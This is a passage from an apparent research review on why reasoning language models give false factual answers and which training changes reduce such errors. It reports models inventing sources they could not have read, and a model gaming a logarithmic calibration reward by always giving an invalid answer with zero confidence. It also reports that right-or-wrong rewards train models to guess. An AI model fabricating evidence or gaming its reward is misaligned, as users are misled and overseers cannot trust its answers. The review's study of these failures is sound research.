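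In the SimpleQA Verified results, thinking helps with simple questions, which have no parts to separate. If it helped mainly by breaking complex questions into parts, complex questions should gain more than simple ones. The results showed no sign of this, but only 97 of the questions count as complex, too few to rule out a difference. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the confidence interval for the gain on complex questions included zero. A proper test would need a simple and a complex version of the same question.

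### More computation before the answer

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it starts an answer. Each token in a reasoning trace adds another pass, and later tokens can use the results. This added computation might help the model recall a fact regardless of which words the trace contains.

Gekhman and colleagues tested this by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with "Let me think." The table shows the results when they repeated the phrase to match each trace's length.

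| Accuracy of single answers | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Real traces | about 28% | about 57% |

By this measure, most of the gain did not depend on the trace's content. Using the phrase only once helped less, so length did matter.

In one example, the model was asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame admitted Mary Engle Pennington, and without thinking it answered 2019. Its real trace only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not run, yet it then gave the correct year, 2018. Repeating "Let me think." also led to 2018, while using the phrase once did not. This example is weak evidence, since a model that gives similar probabilities to two neighboring years could get one right by luck.

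On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler grew, with small fluctuations, until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Gekhman and colleagues measured the benefit with their weighted average of pass@*k* gains, so the best length for a single answer could be different.

Earlier experiments found that filler text did not help models without reasoning training, and later ones produced a benefit by training models specifically to use the filler. Reasoning training may therefore have the side effect of teaching a model to use extra tokens for computation. An experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash alone cannot establish this, because that model differs from the earlier ones in many other ways.

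### Recalling related facts

Real traces still did better than filler, so their content must contribute something. On factual questions, the traces contain possible answers, search plans and related facts, but rarely a derivation. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts help the model recall the answer, much as thinking of one thing can remind a person of another. They call this factual priming.

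To isolate the effect of the recalled facts, one experiment used other Gemini calls to reduce each reasoning trace to a short list of facts. The list excluded facts that only repeated the question and any statement that revealed the correct answer or the one the model had chosen. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered the question again under two conditions: with thinking off and the list in the prompt, and with thinking on and the list in place of the trace.

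A list also adds tokens, so each version needed a control of the same length. The control repeated a sentence stating that the context contained no facts when thinking was off, and "Let me think." when it was on. The lists clearly outperformed the controls in both cases. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the list worked as well as full thinking and used far fewer tokens.

The team illustrates this with a question about the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The team then switched thinking off and gave the model the facts from its earlier thinking, including the first nine kings but not the statement that Birendra was the tenth. The model again named Birendra. When filler of the same length replaced these facts, it named the seventh king.

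This example makes priming look more like derivation than it usually is, because listing nine kings in order is a way of working out who came tenth. A question about a birthplace offers no such sequence. The averages over 1,000 questions in each set are better evidence than this example.

Clues left in the lists could explain part of the result, because the main filter kept facts that mentioned the right answer in another context. When the team removed every fact that mentioned it, the lists helped less but still did considerably better than filler. The model may also have arrived at an answer while writing the trace and then added facts that fit it, in which case those facts would be a result of recall as well as a cause. The experiment can't rule this out, because it shows only that the facts help a model that reads them.

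Gekhman and colleagues conclude that related facts produce most of the benefit of thinking. They base this on pass@*k*, but for single answers the meaningless filler produced most of the gain. The two effects may also overlap, so their shares of the gain need not add up to 100%. All these tests of mechanism used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the balance between the two effects could differ in Qwen3-32B, whose traces the team did not manipulate, and in the leading models of late 2026. It could also shift with training, since Ma and Hewitt found that reasoning models do not use their best reasoning for recall by default.

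### Facts that are too obscure

If thinking mainly helps a model reach stored facts, it should help little with facts the model never stored. WikiProfile contains few facts that a strong model hasn't stored. Even its "rare" facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, and Calderon and colleagues describe its facts as relatively prominent.

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) examined a much larger and more obscure set of facts. Thinking raised the share that counted as known from 10.0% to 11.7% in English and from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic. About three-quarters of the facts remained unknown in English, and 79% in Arabic. These figures exclude the 7–8% of responses that ran out of space mid-trace. The models differ from those in WikiProfile, so the results are not directly comparable, but the gains are small, as the recall explanation predicts.

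Thinking for longer helped little. In a test of gpt-oss-120b on 150,001 facts, raising the effort setting increased the average reasoning trace from 73 to 1,420 tokens, but the share of known facts in Arabic rose by only 4.6 points. Both gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 12B also generated about twice as many reasoning tokens for unknown facts as for known ones.

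## Why can thinking end in a false answer?

Related facts in a reasoning trace can help a model recall an answer, but the model also writes those facts from memory, and nothing checks them. A false statement becomes part of the input for the final answer, just as a true one does.

Reasoning traces that contain false facts end in correct answers less often than traces that don't. Other studies describe models that invent support for a guess, abandon a correct answer or get stuck on one idea. Most of this evidence is correlational, and no study shows what share of false answers any of these problems causes. Thinking also has a mathematical limit on what it can achieve when a model has stored nothing about a fact.

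### False facts in the trace

Gekhman and colleagues audited the traces that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in its 100 attempts at each question. They listed the facts in each trace and used another Gemini call with web search to judge, one at a time, whether each was correct. They discarded traces that contained no facts or whose facts the search could not confirm or refute.

| Facts in the trace | Right answers, SimpleQA Verified | Right answers, EntityQuestions |
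|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Some of this gap must come from the difficulty of the questions. If a subject is obscure, a model is more likely to get both the background facts and the answer wrong, even if neither error causes the other.

To control for question difficulty, Gekhman and colleagues compared traces containing only correct facts with traces containing a false one for the same question. They used only questions that had at least ten traces of each kind and that the model got right sometimes but not always. They plotted each question as a point, with the share of right answers after traces with only correct facts on the horizontal axis and the share after traces with a false fact on the vertical axis. If false facts made no difference, the points should scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 on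 SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, which the team took as evidence that false facts are associated with wrong answers even at equal difficulty.

These slopes are weaker evidence than they seem, because random error in the horizontal variable flattens a fitted line. Each horizontal position is an estimate, based on as few as ten traces. Suppose that false facts had no effect, that the questions' true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and that each question had *n* traces with only correct facts. The expected slope would then be

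slope = *n* / (*n* + 2)

That is 0.83 for ten traces, 0.94 for 30 and 0.96 for 50. Noise alone could therefore produce the reported slopes if most questions had ten to twelve such traces, and would explain less of the flattening if they had more. The average difference between the two kinds of trace on the same question would be a more direct measure, but Gekhman and colleagues report only the slopes.

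Some true but obscure facts were probably labeled false, because the checking model was prompted to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it. The team checked 20 labels by hand and found no errors, but that is a small sample. Traces that list more facts also have more chances to include a false one. If each fact independently had a 90% chance of being right, 73% of traces with three facts would have no errors, compared with 35% of traces with ten. The two groups may therefore also differ in how long the model searched for an answer.

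Even without these problems, the audit would show an association rather than a cause. A model that is already likely to give a particular wrong answer may write false facts that fit it. False facts also do not explain every failure, since 59% of the SimpleQA Verified traces with only correct facts did not end in a right answer.

Changing a claim in the trace and seeing whether the answer changes is a better test of whether the claim caused the answer. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, did this with questions about RFCs, the documents that specify how the internet works. They took questions that the model consistently got wrong, corrected the trace, and let the model continue. The model accepted 72% of the edits, but only 22.5% of the cases ended in a right answer. Edits near the start of a trace had more effect than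 later ones.

The original errors were consistent, so few of these reversals are likely to be due to chance, and false claims in a trace do sometimes cause false answers. More often, correcting one claim was not enough to fix the answer, and in some of the traces the team examined, the model went on to make new errors. Such edits might work better on general-knowledge questions, because the RFC answers were explanations of a few hundred tokens, which can go wrong in more ways than a single name or date.

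### Inventing support for a guess

Zhao and colleagues suspect that long thinking leads to confirmation bias, in which the model looks for support for a guess instead of testing it. In their main example, gpt-oss-20b was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. The correct answer is 1993. At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, and then declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested 2008, then 2004, then 2008 again, and settled on 2005. To support that year, it cited an entry on Mylopoulos's CV, a list on the AAAI website and a sentence it seemed to remember reading, although it had no access to any documents.

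In this example, the model dropped its first guess, 2008, then chose 2005 and invented evidence for it. It also wrote, falsely, that the AAAI had named its first Fellows in 2001, which ruled out the right answer. That error may have contributed as much to the wrong answer as any bias towards 2005.

A second example, from FRAMES, combines the same two problems. The question was who the main villain is in a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years before it. The model assumed that *Wonderlands* came out in 2024, which led it to a game from 2014. It then described a plot about an alien ship called the Ark, partly in the form of a Wikipedia summary, and gave the ship as its answer. It had considered the correct release year, 2022, but rejected it. That year would have led to *Borderlands 2*, whose villain, Handsome Jack, is the right answer.

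Zhao and colleagues also measured how far into a trace the model first mentions the wrong answer it eventually gives. On SimpleQA, this was on average 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the average fell from 68.2% to 26.3%. They conclude that wrong answers appear earlier when the model thinks for longer.

However, the wrong answers probably appear later at high effort when their position is counted in tokens. The positions above are percentages of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b's SimpleQA traces were more than eight times as long at high effort. For example, 45.7% of the way through a low-effort trace of 100 tokens is around token 46, while 17.2% of the way through a high-effort trace of 800 tokens is around token 138, three times as far from the start. This estimate is rough because it uses average lengths and the model got different questions wrong at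 the two settings.

At high effort, 83% of the trace comes after the model first mentions its wrong answer, compared with 54% at low effort, and the wrong answer recurs more often. Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary checking, in which a model names a candidate early and then tests it. Telling the two apart requires the same measurements for right answers, but Zhao and colleagues give positions only for wrong ones. If right answers also appeared early and recurred often, the pattern would describe how the model thinks in general and would not explain why it goes wrong.

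Lu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers on their RFC questions and found little difference in repetition. The model repeated each key claim 1.31 times on average in traces that ended in a right answer and 1.42 times in traces that ended in a wrong one. Repetition rose clearly, to 2.06 times, only when the question contained false statements. Of 863 such questions, the model consistently rejected the errors in 11% and consistently gave a false answer in 56%. These false answers may reflect a tendency to go along with the user, but they have little bearing on benchmarks such as TriviaQA, whose questions rarely contain deliberate errors.

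Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for signs of the same problem inside two Qwen models distilled from R1, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They measured how much the predicted next token changes across a model's last layers, and averaged this over each step of the trace. They interpret a low score as shallow pattern matching and a very high one as overthinking. In traces that contained errors, the scores varied more in the early steps. Attention weights in later steps were also higher for earlier steps with unusual scores, which means those steps had more influence on the tokens that followed.

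This held for mathematics, science and factual questions that need several steps. Sun and colleagues conclude that models return to flawed steps and build on them. But they identified those steps by score alone, without checking whether the steps were false, and a model's attention to a step does not prove that the step changed the answer.

The patterns carry some information about errors. A detector based on them had an AUC of 0.74 on the factual questions for the 7-billion-parameter model. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen flawed trace as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that used only the length of the trace scored 0.58, which is only slightly better than guessing.

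### Drifting away from a right answer

Sometimes a model answers correctly when it responds directly but incorrectly after thinking. Qwen3, for example, assigned Christmas Island to Australia when answering directly and to the United Kingdom after thinking. Wang and colleagues read traces behind such changed answers and often found phrases like "But wait", "Hmm, not sure" and "but I'm getting confused". They conclude that the model usually has the fact but that thinking makes it less certain. In mathematics, a model can check a doubtful step against the numbers in the problem, but a question about Christmas Island provides nothing to check against, so further thinking may only add plausible alternatives.

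That account is reasonable but largely untested. Wang and colleagues did not count the phrases or compare them with those in traces where thinking replaced a wrong direct answer with a right one. Qwen3-8B uses "wait" and "hmm" often in mathematics, even with thinking off, so these words may be part of its normal style. The Christmas Island example is a single pair of responses, so it could be due to chance.

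Lu and colleagues counted similar phrases in traces that ended in right or wrong answers. The wrong answers below are to RFC questions that contained no false statements.

| Average per trace | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 1,029 | 1,409 |
| Hedging words, such as "perhaps" | 16.9 | 37.1 |
| Hesitations, such as "but wait" | 12.7 | 27.9 |
| Returns to an earlier claim | 4.4 | 9.3 |

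Traces that ended in wrong answers contained more than twice as many hedges and hesitations as traces that ended in correct answers, partly because they were longer. Per 1,000 tokens, they contained about 26 hedging words compared with 16, and 20 hesitations compared with 12, or about 60% more of each.

The right and wrong answers were to different questions, though. A model that doesn't know an answer will probably both hesitate and get it wrong, so the hesitation may be a symptom of ignorance rather than a cause of the error. From reading traces, Lu and colleagues believe that returning to a claim makes the model more confident in it without good reason, but the counts cannot confirm this.

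Sun and colleagues describe something like drift within a single trace. They found places where their score jumped to an extreme value and had GPT-4o judge the steps before and at the jump. The step before was often correct, and the step at the jump introduced an error. This would fit a model that reverses its own correct reasoning for no good reason. But all of these steps came from traces already known to contain errors, so a correct step had to be followed by a wrong one somewhere. Running the same test on traces without errors would show how often such a jump is harmless.

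### Repetition and mismatched answers

Yao and colleagues counted two other problems in wrong answers from one model for each training route, using Qwen3-32B to identify them. In "flaw repetition", the model tries what look like different approaches but keeps returning to the same flawed idea, sometimes until it runs out of space. In "think-answer mismatch", the final answer does not follow from the trace.

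| Model | Training route | Repetition, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT, then RL | 5.6% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL alone | 17.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Distilled from R1 | distillation | 9.7% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

The percentages are shares of each model's wrong answers. Even if no response had both problems, the two together would account for only 22.4% of DeepMath-Zero's errors on SimpleQA and 6.8% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's on TriviaQA, so most of the errors need another explanation.

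The differences between the rows are hard to attribute to training. DeepMath-Zero has 7 billion parameters and GLM-4-Z1-32B has 32 billion, and smaller models may repeat themselves more regardless of training. The distilled model's size is unclear because the paper gives it as 7 billion parameters in the table and 32 billion in the text. Yao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, which are not reasoning models, showed neither problem, but this is close to true by definition because a model that writes no trace cannot contradict one.

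Some of the repetitive traces never reach an answer, so they are not factual hallucinations. Yao and colleagues suggest that in these cases the model has stored the fact but cannot retrieve it before reaching the length limit, though they did not test whether the fact was stored.

Mismatch can also help, because a final answer that departs from a trace's wrong conclusion may be right. Yao and colleagues examined only wrong answers, so they could not see such cases. The rate of mismatch among right answers would show whether mismatch does more harm than good.

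### Information that the model does not have

Longer thinking cannot supply a fact that the model never learned in training. Zhao and colleagues state this as a theorem about "arbitrary facts", an idea from Kalai and colleagues. An arbitrary fact is one that can't be inferred from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday. In the simplest version, the right answer *A* is equally likely to be any of *m* candidates, and knowing the answers to other questions doesn't help predict it.

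The theorem uses mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), which measures how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. It is zero if the two are unrelated. For any given question,

*I*(*A*; final answer) ≤ *I*(*A*; trace) ≤ *I*(*A*; trained model)

Training may have stored something about the birthday in the parameters. The model then produces each new token from its parameters, the question, the text so far and random sampling, none of which provides information about the real birthday beyond what the parameters already contain. By the data-processing inequality, processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so thinking cannot add information about the birthday. The same limit applies to sampling many answers and taking a vote, but not to a model with a search tool, which brings in information from outside.

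A standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this limit into a minimum error rate:

probability of no right answer ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2) / log *m*

Here *I* is the information that the trained model holds about the answer, and an abstention counts as an error. For a birthday, *m* is 365. If the model has stored nothing about it, *I* is 0 and the bound is

1 − log 2 / log 365 = 1 − 0.693 / 5.900 ≈ 0.88

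So the model must fail at least 88% of the time, however long it thinks. The true figure is higher, since a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, or 99.7% of the time. Fano's inequality often gives a loose bound. If the model knew only the month, *I* would be log 12, or about 2.48, and the bound would fall to 46%, but the best guess would still be wrong about 97% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, the bound is zero, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

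The bound also weakens when some answers are much more likely than others, such as when a person's name suggests their nationality. The answers to SimpleQA's questions about dates and obscure prizes are closer to arbitrary facts.

This limit is consistent with the evidence that thinking helps models recall stored facts. A hybrid model has the same limit in both modes, but its direct answers may fall well short of it. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA doubled when it thought a little, so its answers at minimal effort cannot have used all the information it had. Zhao and colleagues call a question compute-limited if more computation can still extract more information, and information-limited if the model has too little stored to find the answer.

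We cannot use the theorem to separate these two kinds of question on a real benchmark, because nobody knows how to measure how much information a large model holds about a particular fact. Zhao and colleagues use the theorem to explain why accuracy stops rising as thinking gets longer. That may be right, but the theorem proves only that a ceiling exists and doesn't show how close any model is to it. A model could also stop improving because it fails to retrieve many of the facts it has stored.

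Nor does the theorem predict that longer thinking will produce more false answers. A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero, whatever it has stored. For arbitrary facts, Zhao and colleagues derive

hallucination rate ≥ share answered − (*I* + log 2) / log *m*

If a model with no stored birthdays answers half of the questions about them, at least 38% of all its responses must be false. If it answers every question, the minimum is 88%. Thinking for longer raises this minimum only if it makes the model answer more often. In experiments, several models do answer more often, but this does not follow from the theorem, and Zhao and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

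## Which changes to training or answering reduce these errors?

The largest measured reductions in false answers come from giving a model a search tool and from rewarding it for declining when it would otherwise guess. Training that rewards only right answers usually raises accuracy on closed-book questions by a few points, but it can also make a model answer questions it should decline.

Each remedy also tests an explanation for the errors. For example, if models move away from right answers as they reason, training them not to should reduce errors. If they guess because training rewards it, changing only the reward should change how often they guess.

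### Comparing thinking with direct answers

Wang and colleagues designed a training method called MARGO for questions that a model answers correctly at once but gets wrong after thinking. Ordinary RL on reasoning traces compares each trace only with other traces, so a poor one can look good if the rest are worse. MARGO adds direct answers to the comparison:

1. For each TriviaQA training question, the model writes six answers with thinking and two without.
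2. Qwen3-32B compares each answer with the reference. A right answer earns +1, and anything else, including "I don't know", earns −1. Correct formatting earns a small bonus.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage from the mean and standard deviation of all eight rewards, rather than of the six thinking answers alone.

Suppose two of the six thinking answers and both direct answers are right. The thinking answers alone have an average reward of −0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.94. All eight answers together have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because four of them are right.

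| Answer | Advantage among thinking answers | Advantage in the mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with thinking | +1.41 | +1 |
| Wrong, with thinking | −0.71 | −1 |
| Right, without thinking | – | +1 |

Wang and colleagues compared MARGO with several alternatives. The figures below are average accuracy on TriviaQA, NQ-Open, HotpotQA, PopQA, SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
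|---|---|---|
| Never think | 20.29% | 25.72% |
| Always think | 22.81% | 27.59% |
| Separate classifier decides when to think | 21.49% | 26.63% |
| Model learns when to think through SFT | 20.96% | 25.85% |
| Model learns when to think through RL | 22.94% | 27.64% |
| Ordinary RL on thinking answers | 23.31% | 27.92% |
| MARGO, random training questions | 22.85% | not tested |
| MARGO, selected training questions | 25.49% | 29.57% |

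MARGO scored highest on every benchmark at both sizes. It outscored the original model in thinking mode by 3.0 and 1.6 points on TriviaQA, 1.8 and 2.3 on NQ-Open, and 1.2 at both sizes on HotpotQA. Mathematics scores did not fall, and responses stayed about the same length.

More than a third of the average gain comes from SimpleQA Verified, where accuracy rose from 4.1% to 10.0% for the smaller model and from 4.6% to 9.0% for the larger one. That jump is hard to explain, because the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified come from the full SimpleQA, where the larger model gained only 0.8 points. This would mean that the larger model became slightly worse on the remaining questions. Without SimpleQA Verified, the average gain is 2.0 points for the smaller model and 1.5 points for the larger one.

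Exposing harmful thinking, the reason Wang and colleagues give, may not be why the direct answers help. The prompt template determines whether the model thinks, so in thinking mode, training can only change which traces the model writes. That change depends on the gap between the advantages of right and wrong traces, which in the example is 2.12 among the thinking answers and 2.00 in the mixed group. The mixed group discourages wrong traces more, but it also encourages right ones less. In general, subtracting the same amount from every trace's reward leaves the average direction of training unchanged.

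The mixed group makes a bigger difference when all the thinking answers get the same reward. If all six are wrong and both direct answers are right, ordinary RL gives each thinking answer an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. In the mixed group, each thinking answer gets an advantage of −0.58 and each direct answer gets +1.73.

The selected training questions made such cases common, since Wang and colleagues kept only questions on which the two modes clearly differed. Ordinary RL could learn little from this set because the thinking-mode answers to each question were nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The small gain from ordinary RL is therefore weak evidence that MARGO is the better algorithm. A fairer comparison would train ordinary RL on questions that the model gets right only some of the time in thinking mode. MARGO also depends on the selection, since it gained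 almost nothing from the same number of random questions.

MARGO's results do not show that the hallucination rate fell. Its reward and scoring both treat an abstention like a false answer, so some of the new right answers may have come with new wrong ones on questions the model used to decline.

### Deciding when to think

A simpler remedy would be to use thinking mode only on questions where it helps. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B answered 56.4% of the questions correctly when it always used thinking mode, and 63.9% correctly in at least one of its two modes, thinking or non-thinking. Always choosing the right mode would therefore add 7.5 points, although part of that gain comes from lucky answers that the model would not repeat.

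None of the three methods that Wang and colleagues tried came close. The separate classifier, which saw only the question, and the model trained with SFT to choose a mode both did worse than always thinking. The version trained with RL beat always thinking by about a tenth of a point at most. It is apparently hard to predict from a question's wording whether thinking will help, as one would expect if many changes between the modes are due to chance or depend on the particular trace the model writes.

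### Rewarding right answers to factual questions

Ma and Hewitt tested the idea that reasoning models recall facts poorly because their training rewarded mathematics and code. They trained GPT-OSS-20B with RL on TriviaQA questions and let it generate reasoning before each answer. An exact match with the reference answer earned 1 point, a longer answer that contained it earned 0.5, and anything else earned 0.

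| Benchmark | Exact match | Reference found in extracted answer |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

The right-hand column is the better measure of recall because much of the rise in exact matches reflects shorter answers, which the reward favored. On that measure, the model gained most on the kind of question it had trained on, and its gain on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. SFT on the model's own successful traces raised TriviaQA accuracy to only 63.8%, so RL's gain came from more than imitating those traces.

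It is less clear that the model learned to reason better. The average trace grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement when they read the traces. The trained model often reached the right answer sooner. Yang and colleagues had also improved recall with RL in models that answered without reasoning, so rewarding right answers may help whether or not the model reasons first. To separate the effect of these rewards from that of better reasoning, Ma and Hewitt would have needed to train GPT-OSS-20B with RL and no traces, but they tried only SFT without traces.

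Their reward, like MARGO's, gives no credit for abstaining, and they did not count abstentions separately. Part of the gain could therefore come from answering more questions.

### Rewarding true statements in the trace

If false statements in a reasoning trace cause false answers, rewarding true statements should help. Li and Ng's training method, FSPO, uses such a reward. A detector compares each sentence of the trace with Wikipedia passages about the question. The sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is right.

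FSPO also assigns credit sentence by sentence. Ordinary RL gives every token in a response the same advantage. FSPO reverses the advantage's sign for false sentences when the response's advantage is positive, and for true sentences when it is negative. Training therefore discourages false statements even when the final answer is right.

Li and Ng used FSPO to train three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and a similar set, together with 8,000 mathematics problems. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval's two-way choices and from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA. On HaluEval, FSPO also beat ordinary RL and a version that added the factuality scores to the reward without reversing any signs, so the sentence-level credit seems to matter. The results show that a model can learn to avoid misconceptions and reject false answers, but this may not help it recall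 facts such as a person's birthplace. Li and Ng did not test recall on TriviaQA, NQ-Open, HotpotQA or SimpleQA.

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested recall in *KnowRL*, with mixed results. They first fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models on traces from DeepSeek-R1, then trained them with RL on factual questions. A right answer earned 2 points. A wrong answer earned −1 plus one-fifteenth of a point for each fact in the trace that Wikipedia supported, up to a full point. False facts carried no penalty, so a model could score higher by listing more facts without becoming more careful.

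| SimpleQA accuracy among answered questions | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Skywork-OR1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.92% | 5.19% |
| SFT only | 4.12% | 4.90% |
| KnowRL | 4.56% | 4.58% |

The distilled model improved, mostly because of SFT, while the Skywork model, which had learned to reason through RL, did slightly worse. More than 95% of the answers were still wrong after training. Ren and colleagues left out the questions that a model declined, so we can't tell from these figures how many questions each model answered.

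Testing the parts of the reward separately also gave inconsistent results. In the distilled model after its initial SFT, adding the reward for supported facts to a reward for correct formatting raised SimpleQA accuracy from 3.73% to 6.16%. Without the initial SFT, the same addition lowered accuracy from 2.36% to 1.55%. So rewarding true statements has not yet reliably improved closed-book recall.

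### Rewarding abstention

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of whether rewards train models to guess. They trained the same instruction-tuned models on the same questions with the same RL algorithm, changing only the reward. One reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, as in MARGO. The other gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer, similar to AA-Omniscience's main score.

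The table shows results without documents. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Test and model | Training reward | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | none (original) | 27.7% | 60.1% | 12.2% | 68% |
| | right or wrong | 31.9% | 67.8% | 0.3% | 68% |
| | three-way | 23.5% | 25.0% | 51.5% | 52% |
| Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | none (original) | 43.9% | 49.2% | 6.9% | 53% |
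| | right or wrong | 47.4% | 52.6% | 0.0% | 53% |
| | three-way | 43.8% | 30.9% | 25.3% | 41% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | none (original) | 24.6% | 60.7% | 14.7% | 71% |
| | right or wrong | 34.1% | 65.3% | 0.6% | 66% |
| | three-way | 22.5% | 12.7% | 64.8% | 36% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | none (original) | 34.0% | 53.9% | 12.1% | 61% |
| | right or wrong | 40.2% | 59.8% | 0.0% | 60% |
| | three-way | 33.2% | 18.9% | 47.9% | 36% |

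The right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy in all four comparisons, but it also raised the hallucination rate because the models almost stopped declining to answer. On Natural Questions, the error rate among answered questions did not change, so the whole gain in accuracy came from attempting more questions. MARGO and the training used by Ma and Hewitt may have the same problem, because their rewards also give no credit for abstaining.

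The three-way reward cut the hallucination rate by 18 to 48 points compared with the original models. The models made fewer errors because they attempted fewer questions, since accuracy stayed level or fell by up to four points. The abstentions were well chosen. The Llama model answered only 74.7% of Natural Questions after training, yet its accuracy barely changed, from 43.9% to 43.8%. Declining questions at random until it reached the same answer rate would have lowered its accuracy to about 35%.

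This comes close to the decisive experiment that the survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* called for, and it supports the view that right-or-wrong rewards teach models to guess. Both starting models were instruction-tuned and had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show how large the effect would be in a reasoning model that already writes long traces. The paper's most prominent result, a fall in hallucination from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from a test where the model could read retrieved documents.

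The size of the abstention reward works as a control on caution. In that test with documents, Wei, Yang and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving from −0.5 to 0 reduced false answers by 7.5 points and lowered accuracy by only about one point. Moving from 0 to +0.5 reduced false answers by another 3.6 points but lowered accuracy by six more.

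### Rewarding honest confidence

A model could instead answer every question and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write a trace, an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Their reward is

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer given with 20% confidence earns −0.04. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, and it is then *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and reporting its true chance of success.

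This works only if the penalty has an upper limit. In a small prediction game, Damani and colleagues replaced the squared penalty with a logarithmic one, which has no upper limit. The model learned to always give an invalid answer with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct.

They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions with accompanying passages, then tested it on TriviaQA and SimpleQA without passages. ECE and AUC here are both calculated from the model's stated confidence.

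| Test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | none (base model) | 57.8% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| | ordinary RL | 62.2% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| | confidence reward | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | none (base model) | 13.5% | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| | ordinary RL | 12.4% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| | confidence reward | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 |

The confidence reward barely changed accuracy, but it made the model's stated confidence informative on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA the model remained badly overconfident. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged the answers and was probably lenient, since Yao and colleagues measured only 5.3% accuracy on SimpleQA for the same base model.

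This training does not lower the hallucination rate as SimpleQA defines it. When asked who won the 2018 Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, the model trained with ordinary RL named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence, and the model trained with the confidence reward named David W. Schiedek with 25% confidence. The winner was Annick Bricaud, so both answers count as false under SimpleQA, which gives no credit for hedging. The stated confidence reduces false answers only if someone uses it, for instance to withhold every answer below 50%. Damani and colleagues do not report how many false answers would remain under such a rule.

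The same study may help explain why some models lose factual accuracy after RL on mathematics. Damani and colleagues also applied ordinary RL to the base model using 15,000 mathematics problems, and its TriviaQA accuracy went from 57.8% to 58.3%. DeepMath-Zero, which started from the same base model, lost 20 points in Yao and colleagues' test. Unlike Yao and colleagues, Damani and colleagues prompted the model again whenever a response contained no usable answer. This fits the suspicion that much of DeepMath-Zero's loss came from unfinished responses, though the two models were also trained differently.

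### Choosing better traces

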